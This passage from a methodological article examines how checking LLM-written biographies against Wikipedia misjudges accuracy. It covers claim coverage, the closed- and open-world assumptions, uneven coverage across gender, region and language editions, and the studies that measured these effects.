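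When the evidence came from Wikipedia instead of a web search, the original, untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0% and its supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5, although the biographies were the same. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web search supported, whereas the web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. The two kinds of evidence led to the same verdict on 73% of the model's claims. These figures imply roughly the following breakdown of an average biography with 28 claims.

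| Evidence found | Claims per biography, approximate |
|---|---|
| On the web and in Wikipedia | 5 |
| On the web only | 7 |
| In Wikipedia only | 0.5 |
| In neither | 15 |

If web support were the same as truth, c would be about 0.4 here, lower than in the invented example. This estimate is probably too low, partly because the Wikipedia text came from 2023 and lacked anything editors had added since. The program also searched the article by keywords in windows of 25 words. A sentence such as "She retired in 2011" may be in a window that doesn't contain the person's name or employer, so the verifier could miss facts that the article did contain.

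Unlike the Wikipedia check, the web check also gave credit for any true claim, even one that had nothing to do with the person. When one of the trained versions had no information about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, it wrote that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate. Web pages support such claims, but there is no reason for Suarez's Wikipedia article to include them. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, the untrained model's count of web-supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.6 per biography. Even if Wikipedia had supported none of the removed claims, it would have supported only about half of the rest, so irrelevant material explains some of the gap but not most of it.

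The ranking changed as well. With web evidence, the versions trained with the methods FactGRPO and FLAME scored slightly below the untrained model, but the differences were not statistically significant. With Wikipedia they scored above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. Using Wikipedia therefore made FactGRPO look like a success, although the web evidence had shown no measurable gain in precision. KnowRL, another of the methods, scored significantly worse than the untrained model under both kinds of evidence, and FAITH, which produced biographies of about three words, ranked first under both.

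One possible explanation is that training shifted the model towards claims that Wikipedia covers, which would raise c in the formula without raising p. This is plausible for FLAME, which trains a model to prefer answers with a higher share of supported claims, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of model. Switching from the web to Wikipedia lowered the untrained model's score by 21 points, while the best and worst of the six versions were about nine points apart when checked against the web.

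#### An earlier and smaller check

Min and colleagues had looked into the same problem in 2023 and found it much less serious. They took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about people in their two least famous groups and searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for only three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir about her fight against female genital mutilation, which they confirmed on Google Books. They concluded that Wikipedia contains most of the important information available elsewhere.

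A sample of 30 is small, and the 95% confidence interval for three out of 30 runs from about 2% to 27%. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, about a third of the claims without Wikipedia support had support on the web. The results differ partly because Min and colleagues relied on people who could consult all of English Wikipedia, and people miss less than a keyword search in one article. They also picked obscure subjects, about whom the web has little information and ChatGPT probably invented a lot.

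Wikipedia can also miss a large share of a model's true claims even when few of the rejected claims are true. Suppose Wikipedia supports 20 of a model's 100 claims about obscure people, and 10% of the other 80 are true. The model then made 28 true claims, and Wikipedia missed eight of them, so c is only about 0.71 even though 90% of the rejections were correct. If the model had invented more false claims, a smaller share of the rejections would be wrong, but Wikipedia would still miss eight of the 28 true claims.

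### Missing knowledge or invented details

The three-label results of *LLMpedia*, the encyclopedia that gpt-5-mini wrote from memory, give more detail about the claims that Wikipedia doesn't settle. Saeed and Razniewski started with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and had the model write an article about him with links to other subjects. Their program removed duplicate links and links too general for an article, such as "engineer". The model then wrote linked articles about the remaining subjects, and the process repeated until there were about a million articles. Each subject has a distance from Bush, measured in links.

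A second model, gpt-4.1-nano, checked each article by extracting up to ten claims and comparing them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. Of 1,000 randomly sampled subjects, 567 had a Wikipedia article, and the percentages of supported, refuted and unverifiable claims cover only those 567. Saeed and Razniewski also drew separate samples at each distance.

| Links from Bush | Subjects sampled | With a Wikipedia article, % | Supported, % | Refuted, % | Unverifiable, % |
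|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 94.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 92 | 84.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 200 | 84 | 80.3 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 200 | 67 | 72.6 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 55.5 | 69.0 | 1.2 | 29.8 |
| 6 | 200 | 51 | 56.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 56.7 | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

These figures are not limited to people. Even for Bush himself, Wikipedia left three of the ten claims unsettled.

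Saeed and Razniewski read the results as "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". Far from Bush, they argue, the model makes no more false statements than it does close to him, but it knows things that Wikipedia can't confirm. Their main evidence is that the refuted share stays at 2% or below at every distance while the unverifiable share grows from 4% to 43%, in step with the fall in article coverage. (The fall in article coverage can't be the direct cause, because the percentages leave out subjects without an article. The articles that do exist would have to get thinner with distance. They probably do, though the table doesn't show it.)

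Invented details also end up in the unverifiable column. The checking model was instructed never to count a missing fact as a refutation. In the examples it was given, a claim that a school opened in 1920 is refuted if the evidence dates the school to 1850, but a claim that the Bauhaus influenced its curriculum is unverifiable if the evidence doesn't mention such an influence. The second claim gets that label whether it is true or made up. That is the right way to use the label, but it means that 1.2% is only the share of claims that Wikipedia contradicts, and the share of false claims could be much higher. A human reviewer agreed with 31 of 33 "unverifiable" labels, which confirms that the articles did not settle those claims but doesn't show whether they were true.

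If every supported claim is true, the true precision for the random sample could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The score alone can't narrow this range because, when e is close to zero, S is p times c. A score of 56% at six links from Bush could come from a model that is right 97% of the time, with Wikipedia covering 58% of its true claims, or equally from one that is right 70% of the time, with 80% coverage. In the second case, 30 of every 100 claims would be false and Wikipedia would contradict only one of them. That ratio seems extreme for wrong dates and places, which tend to conflict with something in the article, but it is easier to believe for invented committees, colleagues and minor prizes.

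#### Evidence from the same experiment

Other results from Saeed and Razniewski suggest that some of the unverifiable claims are invented. They compared gpt-5-mini with two open models on 1,000 subjects that all three had written about. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of the claims by gpt-5-mini, 85.8% of those by DeepSeek-V3 and 79.1% of those by Llama-3.3-70B. The subjects and the Wikipedia articles were the same, so thin articles can't explain the differences. Of the claims that Wikipedia could settle, 4.8% of Llama's were wrong, compared with 1.5% of gpt-5-mini's. Llama's additional unverifiable claims are therefore more likely to be inventions than obscure truths, since its error rate on documented facts was three times as high.

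In another trial, gpt-5-mini first listed facts about the subject, keeping only those it rated at least 75% likely to be true, and then wrote the article. With the standard prompt and little reasoning, this step lowered the share of refuted claims from 4.5% to 3.6% and the share of unverifiable claims from 6.0% to 3.4%. The claims that disappeared were therefore mostly unverifiable ones, and the model was presumably less confident in them. Some may have been true but obscure, but a model is also less confident when it is guessing.

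Some evidence also suggests that claims go unsettled because Wikipedia's coverage is incomplete. The companion paper *LLMPEDIA*, from September 2026, gives the example of an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and left six unsettled, and other websites supported five of those six. But this is a single subject, chosen for a demonstration and unusually well documented online. Across the random sample, the web check also left many claims unsettled.

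The companion paper calls the unverifiable claims "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell" and warns that some of the subjects may not exist. This describes the results better than "not a hallucination problem", although the paper repeats elsewhere that the model isn't making more false statements at greater distances. Gaps in Wikipedia probably account for much of the unverifiable share, but the data don't show how much.

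### When a missing fact is evidence against a claim

Testers sometimes have a good reason to treat an unmentioned claim as false. If a model states that someone was president of France and the person's long Wikipedia article contains nothing about it, the claim is almost certainly wrong. The strength of this inference depends on c. Among the claims that Wikipedia does not support, the share that is true is

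$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

The numerator counts the true claims that Wikipedia omits, and the denominator adds the false claims that it does not support. In the first worked example, with p = 0.8, c = 0.5 and e = 0.05, Wikipedia left 59 of 100 claims unsupported, of which 40 were true and 19 false. A tester who called all 59 errors would be wrong about two thirds of the time. If the claims were all of a kind that Wikipedia almost never omits, such as holding the highest office in a country, c might be 0.98. Only 1.6 of every 100 claims would then be true but missing, while 19 would still be false and unsupported, so more than nine out of ten rejections would be correct.

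In database theory, the closed-world assumption treats any claim missing from a database as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small database about Marie Curie that lists her only as a citizen of Poland. The closed-world assumption implies that she wasn't a citizen of Australia, which is correct, while the open-world assumption leaves this unknown. But the database also lists her Nobel Prize in Physics and not the one in Chemistry, so the closed-world assumption would wrongly imply that she never won the Chemistry prize.

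The closed-world assumption suits a payroll database, where anyone who isn't listed isn't an employee, but not a summary of someone's life. FActScore's two labels become a closed-world test if someone reads "not supported" as "false". Adding a third label, for claims the source neither supports nor contradicts, follows the open-world assumption, which is safer. But under a strict open-world reading, a database of positive facts can never justify the answer "no", so a model can invent freely as long as it doesn't contradict anything in the database.

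#### What people found when they examined 30 errors

Min and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen claims by PerplexityAI, the system with a search engine, that their fact-checkers had labeled "Not-supported". In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For example, PerplexityAI claimed that the baseball player Eric Hacker was named Pitcher of the Year, but according to Wikipedia he was named Pitcher of the Week. If Wikipedia is right, these 13 claims are false no matter what else we assume.

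The researchers classed seven claims as "page-level contradiction", which often meant that Wikipedia would have mentioned the fact if it were true. One was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. Articles about actors usually list their films and articles about films usually list the cast, so "contradiction" is a reasonable name for this case, though both lists could omit an uncredited part. Another claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities. His page doesn't mention this either, but the label is misleading here because articles about actors often leave out donations, and the claim could easily be true.

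Of the other ten claims, five were subjective, one was irrelevant to the subject, and one reflected an inconsistency within Wikipedia. The fact-checkers misjudged the remaining three, typically because the information was somewhere other than the subject's own page. For example, Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but only the Wikipedia article about the newspaper mentions it. A checker should therefore look beyond the subject's page before treating a missing fact as evidence against a claim. FActScore's automatic version can't do this because it retrieves passages only from that page.

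Thirty claims from one system are too few to estimate how often each situation occurs.

#### Recognizing a complete list

Between the two extremes, a checker can treat some parts of an article as complete and leave the rest open. Razniewski and colleagues, in their survey, call this a partial-closed world assumption. The simplest version assumes that a source that gives any values of some kind gives them all. This works for birthplaces, since a person has only one, but fails for Curie's awards, where the sample database lists two of what the survey takes to be 37.

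Sources sometimes show whether a list is complete. The film database IMDb marks some cast lists as complete, and a Wikipedia article may give the number of doctoral students a researcher supervised, which readers can compare with the names listed. Wording can also suggest completeness. If a sentence says that Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school, she probably had no other children, because a writer would normally have mentioned them. Programs that look for such clues are not very reliable. In tests on five kinds of facts, they reached F1 scores of 45% to 75% (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found), and they did better with whole paragraphs than with single sentences.

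Combining several weak signals worked better for structured databases. Researchers used signals such as whether the subject had a long Wikipedia page and whether the number of entries had stopped changing, and learned from examples which signals went with complete lists. The resulting rules reached F1 scores of 90% to 100% for nine of ten kinds of facts. A long page was a good sign that a list was complete, although many complete lists belonged to people with short pages. This suggests that a missing award is stronger evidence against a claim about a celebrity than against one about an obscure scientist.

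These results come from the databases YAGO and Wikidata, and lists in ordinary prose are harder to interpret. Marriage was the one exception among the ten, because the rules could not reliably determine whether a person had had more spouses than the database listed. Wikipedia's policy on living people also makes family details a weak basis for such inferences. An article that names one husband is poor evidence that there was never another, and an article that names no children, like Brankaert's, is hardly any evidence that the person has none.

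## How uneven coverage distorts comparisons between groups of people

Testers often compare a model's scores for different groups of people, for example to see whether it makes more mistakes about women than about men. If Wikipedia covers the groups unevenly, the comparison can show a gap where the model has none, or miss one that exists.

### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

Suppose a model's true precision is 80% for both group A and group B, and the false-credit rate is 5% for both. Wikipedia supports 70% of the model's true claims about group A but only 50% of those about group B, whose articles are thinner. The formula S = pc + (1 − p)e then gives

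$$S_A = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 57\%$$

$$S_B = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 41\%$$

A tester who treats these scores as accuracy will report a 16-point bias against group B, although the model is equally accurate about both groups.

When p and e are the same for both groups, the gap equals p times the difference in claim coverage, so it grows as the model improves. In this example, the gap would be 10 points at a true precision of 50% and 19 points at 95%. A developer who tracked the gap over several generations of models could conclude that they were becoming more biased, even though their accuracy had improved equally for both groups.

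Uneven coverage can also hide a real difference in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time about one group and 80% of the time about another. If Wikipedia confirms 62% of the model's correct claims about the first group and 70% about the second, and unconfirmed claims count as wrong, the model scores about 56% for both groups.

### When only the best-documented people have articles

A tester can draw the wrong conclusion even from a perfect set of articles if the people who have them are not typical of their group. Suppose users ask a model about 100 men and 100 women. The model is right 90% of the time about well-documented people and 60% of the time about the rest. All the well-documented people have Wikipedia articles, as do half of the other men but none of the other women.

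| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 60 | 30 |
| Thinly documented | 40 | 70 |
| With an article | 80 | 30 |
| Accuracy for everyone | 78% | 69% |
| Accuracy for people with an article | 82.5% | 90% |

The model is nine points less accurate about the women, but a test that includes only people with Wikipedia articles makes it appear 7.5 points more accurate about them. The same could happen with Africans and Europeans, or with any two groups that face different hurdles to getting an article.

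Women with articles seem to be slightly better known than men with them. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) found that a woman's biography appeared in 1.13 times as many language editions as that of a man with the same profession and birth decade. It also found that women were particularly scarce among people with an article in only one edition.

The difference was reversed for people born before 1900 and among the sociologists whom Adams and colleagues studied. Testers therefore need to measure fame in their own sample.

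### Differences in article length and content

No study seems to have measured claim coverage separately by gender or region, so article length has to serve as a rough substitute. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2021) has the most careful comparison. It uses 444,045 English biographies of living people, collected in March 2020 and excluding very short articles. Each article about a woman was paired with one about a man with similar Wikipedia categories, such as profession and nationality. Over 64,828 pairs, the women's articles averaged 669 words and the men's 792, so the women's were 16% shorter.

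If claim coverage fell in proportion to article length, from 50% to 42%, a model with a true precision of 80% would score about six points lower for women. The real effect is probably smaller, because even a short article usually contains the basic facts a model is most likely to state. The pairs also weren't matched on fame, and the women's articles were on average 18 months younger.

Without matching, comparisons of article length give inconsistent results. *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) found that women's articles were about 1% longer than men's in the English edition, while *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) found that they were about 10% shorter across the 25 largest editions. Field and colleagues showed how much matching affects comparisons between articles about American minorities and articles about other Americans.

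| Average length in words | Group, unmatched | Others, unmatched | Group, matched | Others, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 902 | 711 | 943 | 959 |
| Asian American | 738 | 711 | 792 | 854 |
| Hispanic or Latino American | 973 | 711 | 1,017 | 1,027 |

Before matching, all three groups had significantly longer articles than other Americans. After matching, only Asian Americans' articles differed significantly in length, and they were shorter. These people are all American, so the figures are weak evidence about articles on people who live in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

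Articles about women and men also differ in content. Wagner and colleagues found that the opening sections of women's biographies used more words about family and relationships, although the difference was statistically clear only for people born before 1900. Among more recent subjects, the fact boxes in women's articles named a spouse more often, while those in men's articles more often listed teams, positions and matches played, largely because more of the men were athletes. Even when two articles are the same length, a woman's is therefore more likely to support a model's claims about marriage, and a man's its claims about sports records.

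### Studies that compare accuracy by gender

Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, tested two OpenAI models, long since replaced by newer ones. They asked who had founded certain start-ups from a *Forbes* list, who had won each Nobel Prize, and who had won the Oscars for Best Actor and Best Actress. They asked each question five times and counted a response as a miss if it lacked the right surname or the model declined to answer. The miss rates below are for the least random setting.

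| Missed, % | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up founders | 94.0 | 95.0 | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| Oscar winners | 37.5 | 29.2 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Nobel laureates | 24.1 | 35.2 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

Rhue and colleagues found that the models recalled female Nobel laureates better than male ones, and that GPT-3.5 recalled female Oscar winners worse than male ones. Thin Wikipedia articles cannot explain these gaps, because the study checked answers against lists of founders and winners, and the award lists contain every winner of either gender.

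But fame could explain much of the difference. The female laureates had on average 260% more Google results than the men, and the female Oscar winners had 17% fewer than the men. In both cases the models did better with the better-known group. The study therefore doesn't show that the models treated equally famous men and women differently.

It also shows how refusals complicate a comparison. GPT-4 missed fewer female founders than male founders overall, but it invented names more often for the women and declined to answer more often about the men. A score that leaves out refusals, as FActScore does, could therefore have been higher for the men.

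The coverage objection is much more damaging to an earlier experiment in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (Fan and Gardent, 2022). Fan and Gardent built a system that searched the web for a person and wrote a biography from the results, then scored how closely its wording matched the real Wikipedia article. On a scale from 0 to 100, the system scored 21.8 for a random sample of biographies, 19.3 for women, 18.4 for women in Asia and 17.3 for women in Africa.

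The web pages the system found for the women contained 24.9% of the words in their Wikipedia articles, compared with 39.8% for the random sample. The system therefore had less to work with for the women, and the articles used to score it were also shorter, at 766 words against 892. Either difference could lower the score, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The two samples also weren't matched on profession or fame, and the women came from lists of notable women and from articles that Wikipedia editors had rated highly.

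Fan and Gardent came close to measuring claim coverage. Human reviewers compared 100 generated sections with the corresponding sections of the real articles and found that 68% of the generated information was missing from the real ones. The web pages confirmed 17% of this additional information. So for every 32 pieces of information that Wikipedia supported, about 12 more were confirmed elsewhere, which puts claim coverage at no more than about 73% for those sections. Fan and Gardent did not report separate figures for men and women, which would have shown how much of the gap came from the reference.

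### Studies that compare accuracy by region and profession

In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write biographies of the person who led each country in 2015 and checked them against the English Wikipedia with a version of FActScore. This design holds profession and period constant. Biographies written in English scored an average of 63.2% for leaders in the Americas, 61.3% for those in Asia and 60.7% for those in both Africa and Europe.

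Shafayat and colleagues see a Western bias in their overall results, which cover nine languages, but there is little sign of one in the English scores, where the largest gap between continents is 2.5 points. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so with a few dozen leaders per continent, that gap could easily be due to chance. The similar scores also don't prove that GPT-4 was equally accurate about leaders from every continent. In a separate experiment, they found that shorter reference articles led to larger scoring errors, but they did not report the length of the leaders' articles by continent. If African leaders have shorter articles, GPT-4's score for them may be too low.

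*ListQA* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce lists of facts from Wikipedia about all kinds of subjects. Models scored lowest on African and Asian content and highest on content from the Americas and Europe. The score is a form of F1, which penalizes both missing items and items that are not in the reference. If Wikipedia's lists about African subjects are less complete, a model loses points there for correct additions. The regional ranking may well reflect what the models know, but the test can't establish that.

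*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) isolates the models' knowledge better by having them judge statements from different parts of the world with and without the document that settled each one. With the document, they were right at least 97% of the time, which leaves little room for regional differences. Without it, they did markedly worse on statements from the Global South. The statements and correct verdicts were the same in both conditions, so an incomplete answer key is unlikely to explain the gap. The problem was finding or remembering the evidence. Letting the models search for evidence themselves often made the results worse, and LLaMA 3.3's accuracy fell most on Africa, where it had already been lowest. Automatic scoring may also be less accurate when evidence is hard to find, since the checker is itself a language model.

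#### Answer keys other than Wikipedia

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, has a single answer for each question, so a correct reply can't be marked wrong just because a Wikipedia article is short. *NameBERT* (2026) took the 1,041 questions whose answer is a person's name and used a program to sort the names into 12 groups by likely origin. GPT-4o answered 33.6% of these questions correctly, and its accuracy varied substantially between groups. English names were the most common but did not have the highest accuracy, so frequency alone doesn't explain the pattern.

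The claim-coverage objection does not apply to these differences, but they may reflect which questions people wrote about each group. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) audited SimpleQA and found that only 362 questions, or 8.4%, concerned the Global South, and 128 of those were about Colombia. Questions about the rest of the Global South had, on average, about twice as many design problems as those about the Global North. One such problem was accepting only one archival record as the answer. A model could score badly on these questions because they are harder or more poorly designed, even if it knows equally famous people from both regions equally well.

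Changing the reference database can also change the regional pattern. In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) asked three models to list the coauthors of 1,596 researchers from ten fields and eight world regions, half of them highly cited and half little cited. They calculated the share of each researcher's known coauthors that each model named, once using OpenAlex and once using Google Scholar. OpenAlex lists about 172 coauthors per researcher and Google Scholar about 15, and the lists barely overlap. The same answers from DeepSeek R1 scored 0.54 against OpenAlex and 0.15 against Google Scholar.

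Whether checked against OpenAlex or Google Scholar, DeepSeek R1 did at least twice as well on highly cited researchers as on little-cited ones, so that result looks solid. The advantage of highly cited researchers was significant in every region and field when measured against OpenAlex, but it was not significant in Sub-Saharan Africa or in clinical medicine when measured against Google Scholar. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest that the model represents researchers in these two groups more evenly, but a difference that appears with only one of the two databases is weak evidence about the model.

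They also discarded coauthor lists that had no support in the database, which hides failures and may remove correct answers about poorly documented researchers. They compared only surnames and allowed loose spelling matches, so chance matches are probably more common in countries where many people share a few surnames.

### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

Fame is probably the most important factor to control for. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could say who wrote 9,108 scientific papers, checking their answers against published author lists. The sample was spread evenly across eight fields and 13 citation levels. The error rate was over 98% for rarely cited papers and under 37% for highly cited ones, and the pattern held in every field. With an effect this large, even a modest difference in fame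 between two groups can make a model look biased against one of them.

Period and type of claim also affect how accurate models appear. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that models recognized institutions and places founded between 1900 and 1950 better than older or newer ones. Models answered 37% to 47% of questions about founding years incorrectly, but fewer than 1% of questions about capital cities. These results are not about people, but a group whose biographies contain more dates could plausibly look worse because models get dates wrong more often. The study also found that page views predicted recall better than the number of language editions did, so page views are the better measure of fame for people who have articles.

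Profession affects both what a model can say about someone and what that person's article contains, so testers should compare people in the same profession. They should also match people by article length, but only if they match them by fame too. If women's articles tend to be shorter, a tester who matches on length alone may compare unusually prominent women with ordinary men.

Matching on all four still doesn't guarantee equal claim coverage, because articles of the same length can contain different facts. None of the studies above that used Wikipedia as the reference measured true precision and claim coverage for each group. With both, a tester could divide the gap in scores exactly. If e is the same for both groups,

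$$S_A - S_B = (p_A - p_B)(\bar{c} - e) + \bar{p}\,(c_A - c_B)$$

where p̄ and c̄ are the averages of the two groups' values. The first term comes from the model and the second from the reference. For example, suppose the model is right 85% of the time about group A, with 70% coverage, and 75% of the time about group B, with 50% coverage, and e is 5%. The scores are 60.25% and 38.75%. Of the 21.5-point gap, 5.5 points come from the model and 16 from Wikipedia.

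#### A design that would separate the two causes

A suitable study would start from a list that doesn't depend on Wikipedia, such as the staff of many universities or the members of many parliaments, and include people without a Wikipedia article. It would pair people from the two groups being compared by profession, birth decade and a measure of fame available for everyone, such as citations or press coverage. The model would write a biography of each person, and the researchers would report refusals separately.

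Human checkers who don't know the purpose of the comparison would then look for evidence for each claim in newspapers, archives and local-language sources, spending the same effort on each person. Where possible, they would also ask the subjects themselves, because the web may have less information about one group too. The checks would give p for each group. Comparing the same claims with Wikipedia would give c and e for the people who have articles, and the results for everyone else would show whether leaving them out had hidden a gap. Claims that nobody could settle would have to count as true in one calculation and false in another, to show how much they could change the result.

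Comparing the true precision of biographies between two groups of people would be expensive. In a sample of 44 ChatGPT biographies that Shafayat and colleagues took from the original FActScore data, the scores from human annotators had a standard deviation of about 24 points. If true precision varies as much, a study would need roughly 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, although close matching would reduce that number. At 30 claims per biography, that makes more than 20,000 claims to check.

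Wikidata offers an easier preliminary check. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in the database, cites one study that found its entries for men and women similar in quality and in the share of properties they contained. If a gender gap appeared when testers used Wikipedia articles but disappeared when they checked the same basic facts against Wikidata, the articles would be a more likely cause than the model.

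Wikidata often lacks the information needed to assign people to groups. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) found that only 38% of the people in it had a recorded citizenship and fewer than 1.2% a recorded ethnicity. A comparison of nationalities that uses the citizenship labels therefore leaves out most people, and those who remain are probably better documented.

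## The choice of language edition and date

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and volunteers edit them every day. A tester who checks a biography against Wikipedia has to choose an edition and a date, and either choice can change whether a claim is supported.

### How much the editions have in common

Editions differ enormously in size. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, list 6.8 million articles for English, 2.6 million for French, 162,000 for Hindi and 80,000 for Swahili. For *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) matched facts from Wikidata to passages in 316 editions, as they stood on 1 November 2025. Five languages supplied 63.4% of the passages, and the bottom 200 supplied 2.7%. About 61% of the facts concerned subjects with articles in at least two languages, but the program found the fact itself in two languages only 32% of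 the time. (It missed an estimated 24% of the matches it should have found, so the real overlap is larger.)

Articles about the same person in different languages are usually not translations of each other. *Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies Across Languages* (Samir, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces InfoGap, a program that measures how they differ. It splits two articles into facts, finds the closest matches for each fact in the other article, and uses a language model to classify whether they convey the same information. Its results agreed fairly well with human judgments (F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers ran a cheaper version on 2,700 biographies, half of them about LGBT people and half about similar people who are not LGBT.

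| Median share of facts also found in the other edition | Everyone, % | French or Russian nationals, % |
|---|---|---|
| English article's facts, in the French one | 35 | 52 |
| French article's facts, in the English one | 55 | 29 |
| English article's facts, in the Russian one | 23 | 29 |
| Russian article's facts, in the English one | 66 | 44 |

The local edition doesn't always contain more about local people. Over the whole sample, the English articles contained more information, but the French articles contained more about the 148 French nationals. If the number of shared facts is about the same whichever edition they are counted from, the French articles about these people had nearly twice as many facts as the English ones. By the same rough calculation, the English articles about the 66 Russians had about one and a half times as many facts as the Russian ones.

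Even for a very famous American, a foreign edition may mention facts that the English one leaves out. According to Samir and colleagues, the Russian article on Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, mentioned that he had asked employees to donate to help Ukraine, but the English article left this out. They also found 274 biographies of LGBT people in which the Russian article omitted favourable facts from the English one at a higher rate than neutral facts. A model that repeated those favourable facts would lose points if it were graded against the Russian edition, and not only because the Russian articles were brief.

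The gap can be much wider for people who are little known abroad. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, compared the English articles on 300 women with the French, Chinese or Azerbaijani articles on the same women. The English articles averaged 31 claims and the others 89. The English articles fully covered only 13.9% of the claims in the non-English ones. Another 26.2% added detail to something in the English article, 48.6% had no counterpart there, and 11.4% conflicted with it.

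Song and colleagues deliberately chose women with richer articles in the other language, so these figures are not typical. The conflicts are more worrying, since one edition may refute a claim that another supports. Song and colleagues suggest that these conflicts could come from errors, missing context or articles written at different times. Some may also be mistakes by the program that compared the claims, which the researchers had tested mainly on artificially altered pairs.

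### Checking biographies against other editions

Shafayat and colleagues tried replacing the English reference with articles from eight other editions. They used 157 people from the original FActScore study, whose biographies human fact-checkers had already labeled. They translated each article into English, ran their automatic checker against it, and compared the resulting score with the human one. The average error was close to zero with the English article, larger with French, Spanish and German articles, and generally larger still with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. The error fell roughly linearly with article length.

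But the human fact-checkers had used English Wikipedia. The "error" therefore measures the distance from what English Wikipedia supports, so the English edition was almost certain to have the lowest error. The experiment shows that a short article is a poor substitute for a long English one, but it can't show how many true claims only the other edition would have confirmed.

In a second experiment, Shafayat and colleagues picked 100 people per language who had unusually long articles in that language and an English one as well. The English articles were still much longer. After translation, the French articles averaged 3,617 words against 6,570 in English, the Korean ones 1,521 against 5,144, and the Swahili ones 866 against 5,003. The people were mostly famous politicians, religious figures, athletes and singers, so the comparison is weak evidence about people known only locally.

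Chataigner and colleagues compared the two kinds of checking. They had six open models write biographies of 485 people in 19 languages. They translated the biographies into English and checked them against English Wikipedia, and separately checked the originals against Wikipedia in the same language. Both checks used article summaries instead of full articles.

| Language of the answer | Score against English, % | Score against same language, % | Claims per answer, English check | Claims per answer, same-language check |
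|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8 | 70.3 | 82 | 103 |
| High-resource, such as French | 69.3 | 58.5 | 73 | 65 |
| Medium-resource, such as Hindi | 61.3 | 47.8 | 59 | 49 |
| Low-resource, such as Swahili | 47.6 | 44.4 | 34 | 53 |

"High-resource" languages are those with a lot of text on the web. The English row works as a control because both checks used the same reference there. The scores still differ by 1.5 points and the claim counts by 21, so the procedure adds some noise. The drops of 11 and 13.5 points in the next two rows are too large for that noise to explain, and thin local summaries are a plausible cause. But the checker, a small Mistral model, also had to work in languages it handled less well, and it often translated claims into English without being told to.

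The low-resource row is harder to explain because the score fell by only three points, even though these languages have the smallest editions. The checker split the same answers into 34 claims after translation and 53 without it, so the two scores have different denominators.

Chataigner and colleagues also scored the Wikipedia summaries themselves against English Wikipedia. English summaries typically scored 90% to 100% when checked against themselves, but summaries from other editions scored much lower. A model that copied a Polish summary word for word would therefore lose points when checked against English Wikipedia, even if everything in the summary were true.

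They conclude that translating answers and checking them in English is the most suitable method. This is reasonable for their sample, which Americans and English speakers dominate. But each of the 485 people needed an article in all 19 languages, including Javanese, and that requirement excludes nearly everyone whose article in their local language would be the better reference.

### English, the local edition or both

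Suppose Odile Brankaert, the invented Belgian hydrologist, also has a Dutch article, which lists the dykes she designed and a provincial prize. If a model mentions the dykes and the prize, English Wikipedia will not support either claim. Switching to the Dutch edition solves this problem for Brankaert, but it could leave true claims about an American hydrologist unsupported if his Dutch article is only three sentences long.

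Even for someone with a good local article, neither edition is enough on its own. For a French person with the median overlaps that Samir and colleagues found, the English article would support about six of 20 claims drawn evenly from the French article, and the French article would support about ten of 20 drawn evenly from the English one. Real answers probably contain a larger share of the basic facts that both articles include, so fewer claims would go unsupported, but some still would.

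One remedy is to count a claim as supported if any edition supports it. Shafayat and colleagues found that combining several European editions, or all eight non-English ones, brought the error close to zero. Combining only the Asian editions left an error of about 20 points, which was still lower than with just one of them. Combining editions doesn't help when a person has only one article and it is short.

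Adding language editions also makes the reference more permissive. If one edition gives a birth year of 1951 and another 1952, both years will pass, although at least one is wrong. In the formula S = pc + (1 − p)e, adding editions raises both claim coverage, c, and the false-credit rate, e. Shafayat and colleagues did not handle contradictions between editions. A safer rule is to set conflicting claims aside for a person to examine.

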